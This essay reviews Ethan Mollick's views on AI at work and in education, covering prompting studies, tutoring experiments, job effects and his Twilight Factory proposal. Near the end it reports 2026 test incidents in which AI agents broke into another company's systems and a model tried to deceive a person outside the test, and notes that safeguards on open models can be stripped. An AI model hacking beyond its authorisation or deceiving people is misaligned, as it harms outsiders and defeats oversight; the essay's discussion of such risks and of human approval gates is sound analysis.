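Much popular prompting advice concerns wording, such as saying please or offering the model a tip. Mollick, Meincke and colleagues tested this advice in the Prompting Science Reports, a series they began in 2025. They asked models the same difficult questions many times and found that politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, with no reliable way to predict which. Threats and offers of money generally made no difference. Asking a model to reason step by step slightly improved older models' answers on average but did little for models that already reason before answering.

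They also found that telling a model it is an expert generally does not make its factual answers more accurate. This narrows Mollick's rule about telling the AI what kind of person it is, though a role can still set the tone or point of view of an answer. In another study, with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, Mollick and colleagues found that models respond to forms of persuasion that work on people.

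The Procter & Gamble results also suggest that the exact wording of prompts matters little. Mollick and Lilach Mollick, his wife and research partner, helped with the prompt training, and everyone using AI received a list of recommended prompts. Only 38% used them, and the rest did equally well. This does not show that training is useless, because everyone had an hour of it and those who didn't use the list may have been more confident users.

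Mollick's prompting has become much looser. For the charts in his October 2026 post, he gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, looked at many versions and kept asking for improvements. He now puts more weight on context, and told Sana that AI often does much better with a project's history than with instructions alone.

### Secret cyborgs and user-led invention

If the people who know a job are the ones who find uses for AI in it, a company depends on them to share what they learn. Mollick argues that many don't, and calls them "secret cyborgs". Some work for firms that ban AI, so they use it on their own devices. Others worry that colleagues will think less of their work, or that their employer will cut jobs if they reveal a faster method.

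He therefore advises companies to reward people for disclosing what they do with AI. He recommends combining "leadership, lab, and crowd". Leaders set the direction and the incentives, employees (the crowd) try AI on their own work, and a small dedicated group (the lab) builds the best discoveries into tools for everyone. In a company of 50 people, the lab might be the chief executive working on it two days a week. Mollick distrusts consultants who sell a ready-made playbook. He also warns against early performance targets, because a demand for a 10% improvement leads people to speed up what they already do. He says that Meta's leaderboard of who used the most AI was "obviously not the right approach".

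Usage data are consistent with the idea that companies learn by doing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount of text it generated rose about fourfold by March 2026. The researchers, who work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. But more text does not necessarily mean more value, and the data cannot show whether employees or managers found the useful applications.

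Mollick's advice also conflicts with a recommendation from his co-authors. Candelon and colleagues want companies to track how employees interact with AI, because a self-automator and a cyborg can accept the same proportion of the AI's output. Tracking would help managers spot careless delegation, but workers who expect their employer to examine their chats have another reason to use a private account.

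### Jobs

Mollick is unsure how AI will affect employment. At the end of 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that AI was probably not yet responsible for large changes in the labour market. But he pointed to research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggesting that firms were hiring fewer junior people in fields such as software. He thought the AI companies' goal of replacing all human labour within a couple of years was a little unrealistic, but he would not rule it out.

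By 2026 Mollick was more worried about junior jobs. He told Sana that junior employees get better results by using AI than by doing the work themselves, and that their managers would often rather give the work to AI. He still saw plenty of room for people, because even small gaps in what AI can do create a need for human work.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent many more messages to ChatGPT than senior workers. This could mean that AI makes junior staff more productive and worth hiring, or that it is learning to do most of their work. Chatterji and colleagues also cite research by Kim and Koning showing that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. Neither result shows how many jobs AI has removed or created across the economy.

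### From co-intelligence to the conjurer

In June 2026, Mollick announced his second book on AI in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, a post on One Useful Thing. He wrote that co-intelligence belonged to a world in which people worked back and forth with a chatbot and added their own knowledge and scepticism. The first really capable coding agents had arrived in late 2025, and he expected other fields to follow. He had recommended close supervision because chatbots made many mistakes and could not act on their own. But agents could now do hours of work that independent judges often rated as highly as an expert's.

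That October, Mollick added a third way of working with AI, the conjurer, to the centaur and cyborg of *Co-Intelligence*. A conjurer summons agents, assigns them work and evaluates the results. He explained that centaurs and cyborgs stay in the loop, but "you can only be in so many loops at once". He called conjuring the most powerful way to use AI and warned that it reduces people's control over how the AI gets its results.

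The same person can work in several of these ways. Mollick wrote every chapter draft of *Co-Existence* himself and used AI models for feedback and fact-checking, but he had Claude Code build the book's website from a few instructions. In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)* (Arnold, 2026), a blogger who works in education sorts her tasks in the same way. She delegates a weekly digest of staff circulars to AI but will not let it do the first reading of her qualitative research data.

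AI's limits are still uneven, and Mollick still tells people to map them for their own work. But finding those limits now takes longer, since an expert can check a chatbot's paragraph in a minute but may need days to check a long project. Mollick has weakened the claim that a person improves on the AI. He describes *Co-Existence* as a book about AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you", and he now asks when people should refuse its help and when they should hand over the work entirely. Deciding case by case fits the meta-analysis better than a general rule that people should stay in the loop.

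In *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan objects that each generation of models leaves people less say in the work. He quotes Mollick's account of making the isochrone map with Fable, in which the model made hundreds of small choices without him. "I no longer steer; I commission," Mollick wrote. Carrigan concludes that people cannot have the sustained agency over these models that they had over those of 2025. This goes too far, because a user can tell an agent to stop and ask at certain points, and Mollick's proposed Twilight Factory would build such stops into the work. But every stop takes time, and people delegate in large part to save time.

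Mollick responds to the opacity of AI by arguing that managers don't know what goes on in their employees' heads either, and that organisations have long combined the work of fallible people to get more reliable results. But managers have usually done work similar to what they supervise. Rousse and Scapini point out that people using AI must often supervise work they could not do themselves, while remaining responsible for the outcome.

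This is a serious problem for the conjurer, because only evaluation separates a conjurer from a self-automator. The experiments give little reason to assume people will evaluate well. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI were worse at picking their best idea, and in the consulting experiment graders found wrong answers more persuasive when AI had helped write them. Arnold used an AI tool to draft her list of examples. It sometimes confused Mollick's three terms, and she caught the mistakes because she had read the book.

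## Learning, meaningful work and the risks of AI

### The Homework Apocalypse

People need knowledge to catch an AI's mistakes, and students have long gained much of that knowledge by writing essays, reading and solving problem sets. In the summer of 2023, Mollick warned teachers in *The Homework Apocalypse*, a One Useful Thing post, that AI could now do most of this work. GPT-4 could write an essay in a student's style with real references. Bing's chatbot read a business case Mollick had written and produced what he considered a good first answer for a class discussion. He has since told Knowledge at Wharton that "homework is over".

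Homework was losing its value before chatbots arrived. Mollick cites a study at Rutgers in which homework improved test grades for 86% of students in 2008 but only 45% in 2017, when more than half were looking up answers online. AI extends the problem to essays and other assignments that have no answer to look up.

Mollick does not think teachers can solve this by catching cheats. A few rounds of prompting defeat detection software, which also wrongly flags people's own writing as AI-generated, especially that of non-native English speakers. In *Post-apocalyptic education* (One Useful Thing, 2024), he added that teachers are bad at recognising AI writing but believe they are good at it, which he calls the "Detection Illusion".

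That leaves changing the assessment. Mollick sees essays written in class as a useful stopgap and a ban on AI at home as unworkable. He required students in his own classes to use AI, and told NPR (2023) that he asked only that they be honest about what they used it for and which prompts they gave it. He also held them responsible for its errors. This worked well with GPT-3.5, which made so many obvious mistakes that students had to check everything, but GPT-4's subtler errors made grading harder. In the long term he prefers the "flipped" classroom, where students learn at home from videos, readings or AI tutors and spend class time on activities. An economics teacher at the University of Oklahoma commented under the 2024 post that he allows any AI on coding assignments and then examines each student in conversation, but that this would not scale beyond classes of about 20.

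### Giving AI a role in the lesson

Ethan and Lilach Mollick have also tried to make AI useful for teaching. The Report Card with Nat Malkus, an education podcast, lists three papers they wrote in about a year, all with methods or prompts for teachers. The best known, *Assigning AI*, describes seven roles for a chatbot: tutor, coach, mentor, teammate, tool, simulator and student. As a simulator, the AI plays out a situation such as a negotiation so a learner can practise. When the AI is the student, the learner teaches it and has to notice what it has misunderstood.

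Their mentor prompt shows how this works in a writing class. The AI asks the student what the work is meant to achieve and then what their level of education is, waiting for a reply each time. It reads the draft, gives specific feedback on what works and what to improve, then asks for a revision and compares it with the original. The student does all the writing and gets more detailed comments than most teachers have time to give.

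### Help that explains and help that does the work

The experiment Mollick cites most often on this subject took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty maths classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks only, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with an AI tutor with safeguards. They gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes in its prompt, and instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

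| Estimated average score, out of 100 | Textbooks only | Plain GPT-4 | Safeguarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% (5.4 points) lower than those who had used only textbooks. The tutor's users did about as well as the textbook group, so the safeguards prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. Students with plain GPT-4 did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done much better.

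The chatbot's mistakes were probably not the main cause. Plain GPT-4 answered only 51% of the practice problems correctly when Bastani and colleagues tested it, but its reasoning errors on a practice problem had no clear effect on how its users did on the matching exam question. The researchers concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model would not fix the problem, and might encourage students to rely on it more.

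Mollick has described this result as a 17% drop on a "final exam" after students used AI for homework, but the students practised in class and took each exam at the end of the same session. The experiment therefore measured how much they had just learned and cannot show lasting damage.

In *Choosing to Stay Human* (One Useful Thing, 2026), Mollick contrasts the Turkish study with a five-month Python course in Taipei, run by many of the same researchers. Students whose AI tutor chose a personal sequence of problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI. The loss in Turkey was about 0.19 standard deviations, so the benefit and the harm were similar in size, although the courses and exams were very different.

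Mollick concludes that whether AI helps or hurts learning depends on how people use it. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) partly supports this. Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies that could credibly test cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one study, American college students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. In several others, AI tutors and hint systems did no better than ordinary materials.

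Mollick's conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. Walker and colleagues point out that the studies also differ in their tools, tasks and students, and that no one has established that the type of use explains the different results. Hardly any study followed students for more than a week after the lesson, and most of the research is on university students.

### What a tutor cannot supply

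Many educators doubt that better tutoring software addresses the real difficulty. In *Con Academy*, Bilbro (2025) argues that students lack "wise, caring mentors" who can motivate them to think hard, and that access to information was never the main barrier. He mainly criticizes Salman Khan, the founder of the online tutoring service Khan Academy, but he also mocks Mollick's centaurs. Khan had promoted a study in which pupils who used his lessons for at least 30 minutes a week made unusually large gains. Bilbro found that only 18,009 of the 329,957 pupils in the study, or 5.4%, had used them that much. Cognitive Resonance's *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education* quotes Khan's later concession that his AI tutor was "a non-event" for many students.

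In *Against "Brain Damage"* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Mollick answers that AI works best alongside teachers. He points to a World Bank experiment in Nigeria, where students used GPT-4 with a teacher's guidance in a six-week after-school programme and made large gains. But he acknowledges that the comparison group had no programme, so the teachers or the extra hours could account for part of the result. He admits in his 2026 post that the learning modes in commercial chatbots only help "someone who wants to learn". He and Bilbro largely agree on motivation, but they disagree about whether AI can free teachers to motivate students or will distract schools from the need for teachers.

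In the 2025 post, Mollick also advises adults to "think first, write first, meet first." He recommends writing down your own ideas before asking an AI, because its suggestions make it harder to think of anything else.

### The Button

The same temptation exists at work. In *AI's ability to write for us*, an excerpt from *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) predicted that every office program would soon have a button that drafts whatever the user needs to write. He called it The Button and expected everyone to press it.

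His main example is the reference letter. A good one takes a professor a long time, and that is partly why it means something: someone who spends an afternoon on a letter presumably thinks well of the student. Mollick calls this "setting our time on fire" to show that a letter is worth reading. Economists call it costly signalling. Suppose a letter costs $c$ in effort, and getting the student a job is worth $v_H$ to a professor who strongly supports them and $v_L$ to one who doesn't. A carefully written letter distinguishes the two professors only if

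$$v_L < c < v_H.$$

Once AI pushes $c$ below $v_L$, both professors send an excellent letter, and its quality no longer shows how much either of them cares.

This leaves a conscientious professor with a dilemma, because the AI's letter may also be better. Mollick still writes his own but wonders whether he is doing his students a disservice. Employers could rely more on the professor's reputation, since someone who praises everybody will lose credibility however little effort the letters take. Reputation doesn't help with performance reviews or college essays, where the effort was meant to show that the writer had thought about a particular person or problem.

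Mollick expected a "crisis of meaning" as people sent AI-written documents to colleagues who used AI to read and answer them. Some of this work was always ceremonial, and AI makes that harder to ignore. He thought people would find new sources of meaning, as painters did after photography. By May 2026 he was complaining about AI-written comments online, which he called "meaning-shaped attention vampires" because readers spend effort looking for a point that isn't there.

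### How juniors become experts

Using the Button also deprives people of practice. A junior analyst's first drafts may have little value to the company, but the analyst learns by writing them and having a senior colleague correct them. Mollick fears that firms will give this work to AI and stop producing experts. He observed in 2024, in a remark quoted by Willison, that AI is most useful to people expert enough to spot its mistakes, and least helpful in the work that made them experts.

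Mollick wrote in May 2026 that current AI solves the case that misled consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. The danger he sees now is that consultants who accept the AI's correct answer will not learn to be good consultants. He cites a small Anthropic study of programmers doing an unfamiliar task. Those who let AI do all the work could not answer questions about it afterwards, while those who asked for explanations or used AI for only part of the task seemed to avoid this problem.

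Experts may lose skills too. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who had used AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. When the AI was unavailable, their detection rate fell to 22.4%, lower than before they started using it. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Cash and colleagues also think AI is more likely to erode specific skills than basic mental abilities.

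The fall in junior hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found may also be preventing people from developing expertise. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, cites their estimate of a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment was more stable among older workers in the same occupations.

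In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick suggested that AI coaches could give novices the feedback they need. A set of reading notes, "*Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick", called the idea interesting but said Mollick was "just making all this up". The tutoring studies have since made the idea more plausible, but they tested students taking short courses. Becoming an expert takes years, and an employer has to pay for them.

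### Four futures

Mollick ended *Co-Intelligence* with four scenarios for AI:

- **As good as it gets.** AI stops improving, and society has only to absorb what already exists.
- **Slow growth.** AI improves steadily, at a pace that gives people and institutions time to adjust.
- **Exponential growth.** AI keeps improving at an accelerating rate, and changes arrive faster than institutions can handle them.
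- **The machine god.** AI surpasses people at everything, and human dominance ends.

In 2024 Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that the middle two scenarios were the most likely. He included the machine god because "enough serious people" worried about it. He also argued that focusing solely on superintelligence "robs us" of the ability to consider worlds where AI is everywhere but people control it (quoted in Wink, 2024). In those worlds, people still choose how schools and employers use AI.

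People who give priority to existential risk have a strong reply. Society can learn from a wave of fraud or a badly designed school policy and correct it, but it cannot learn from extinction. Spending $C$ to lower the probability of a catastrophe with loss $L$ by $\Delta p$ is worthwhile when $\Delta p \cdot L > C$. If $L$ is large enough, this can hold even if the machine god is the least likely scenario, so showing that other futures are more probable does not settle where attention should go. Mollick avoids part of this objection by writing "solely", but few people want society to ignore every other harm. His argument needs evidence that worrying about extinction reduces attention to nearer problems.

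The scenarios also overlap. The third, exponential growth, describes how fast AI improves, and enough of that growth could lead to the fourth, the machine god.

The record since 2024 rules out the first scenario and best fits the third. Mollick wrote in September 2026 that AI was "still on an exponential curve", and benchmark results support this, although gains in everyday work are harder to measure. Use of AI looks more like slow growth, since by his account most people barely use what current models can do. None of this shows whether AI will eventually become a machine god, but it weakens the case for treating that as a remote concern.

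### Fakes, flattery and models nobody can recall

Some of the more immediate harms would have occurred even if AI had stopped improving. In February 2023 Mollick took a few minutes to make a deepfake of himself giving a lecture he had never given, using a photograph, about a minute of recorded speech and a few cheap tools. He concluded that people could no longer treat video or a familiar voice as proof of who was speaking.

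He has also worried about chatbots that flatter. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o praise its users excessively. Mollick thought this showed that a small change to a model's personality can affect a huge number of people, and he was more concerned about companies eventually combining an appealing personality with skill at persuasion. GPT-4's success in persuading consultants to accept a wrong answer gives some reason for this concern.

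Safeguards inside a model offer little protection once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then download the model and change it. Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that people can strip the controls from a powerful open model "with just a little bit of work" and that scammers can take advantage. A company can update or shut down a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

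### From unlikely to "not hypothetical"

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into another company's systems, and an Anthropic model in a British government test tried to deceive a real person outside the test. In August, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that these incidents show AI's cybersecurity and control risks "are not hypothetical". He noted that the testers had removed the usual safeguards, and he did not see the incidents as evidence that AI was conscious or wanted things as people do.

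In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick had discussed loss of control mainly in the fourth scenario. Now he was describing small versions of it in existing systems, and his concern no longer depended on superintelligence.

Mollick still argued for paying attention to present AI. In September 2026 he wrote that the people worried about future AI were not wrong, but that "a sole focus on future AIs" overlooks how capable the present ones are. In 2024 he had defended this position by arguing that moderate scenarios were more likely, but in 2026 his reason was that existing models could already transform large parts of the economy.

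### The Twilight Factory

His response to the incidents was a proposal for organising work. Some software companies are trying to build "dark factories", where machines do so much that the lights can stay off. At one of them, StrongDM, people decide what to build but neither write nor review the code. Ethan and Lilach Mollick propose a Twilight Factory instead, in which agents do most of the work and a separate "facilitator" agent decides when to involve people. They list four occasions:

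- **Approval.** Agents should ask before they spend money, contact outsiders, open sensitive material or go beyond their authority. One of Mollick's own agents emailed a colleague because he had earlier given it permission to send messages.
- **Expertise.** Agents should consult people who know more about part of the task, since AI's abilities are still uneven.
- **Variety.** Agents should seek out human ideas because AI's own tend to be alike.
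- **Interesting decisions.** Agents should leave people some of the choices that make work engaging. If people get only the approvals and the failures, Mollick writes, "we will have automated the wrong half of the job."

The first and last of these raise the hardest problems. An agent that misjudges its authority may also misjudge when it needs approval, and the facilitator is an AI too. The need for approval before anything dangerous therefore has to be enforced by limits the agents cannot change. For example, an agent might have no access to a payment system until a person grants it.

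A reader commented under the post that managers have no motive to preserve the enjoyable parts of a job if doing so makes automation less efficient. He added that employers already exploit people who love their work, such as teachers and journalists, by paying them less. Mollick had argued in the post that people who make no interesting decisions never develop the judgment their employer will later need. That is a good reason for companies as a group to keep work interesting, but a weaker one for any single company, which can leave the training to others and hire the experts they produce. The Mollicks have not tested the proposal, so nobody knows how much it would reduce efficiency.

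### Slow institutions and fast rules

Mollick thinks many worries about AI are about how slowly institutions react to it. In 2024 he told Knowledge at Wharton that he favoured "fast regulations", with regulators watching closely and acting as harms emerge, because too many rules in advance could block good uses. He believed the main AI companies took security seriously but said regulators were "not there yet".

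This approach suits harms that are visible and reversible, such as a new kind of fraud. It works poorly for open-weight models, because a rule made after the harm cannot retrieve copies already released, and it gives no protection against a catastrophe that happens once. Mollick also complains that institutions are slow, which weakens the case for a policy that needs them to act quickly.

Mollick is not quite consistent about how he divides responsibility between individuals and governments. In *Choosing to Stay Human* he writes that much of the problem of over-reliance "is going to come down to us", but also that AI companies and employers are setting defaults that will be hard to reverse. According to a Spoken Goods summary of a 2026 podcast, he said that government policy matters more than individual preparation in dealing with deepfakes, job losses and people's attachments to chatbots.

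He is much less specific about what the policy should be. He describes the danger of open models without saying whether governments should restrict them, and he acknowledged the September 2026 debate about AI's risks without backing a particular remedy. This fits his general view of the field. He told Sana that he had concluded, after talking to the labs and to chief executives, that "nobody knows anything".
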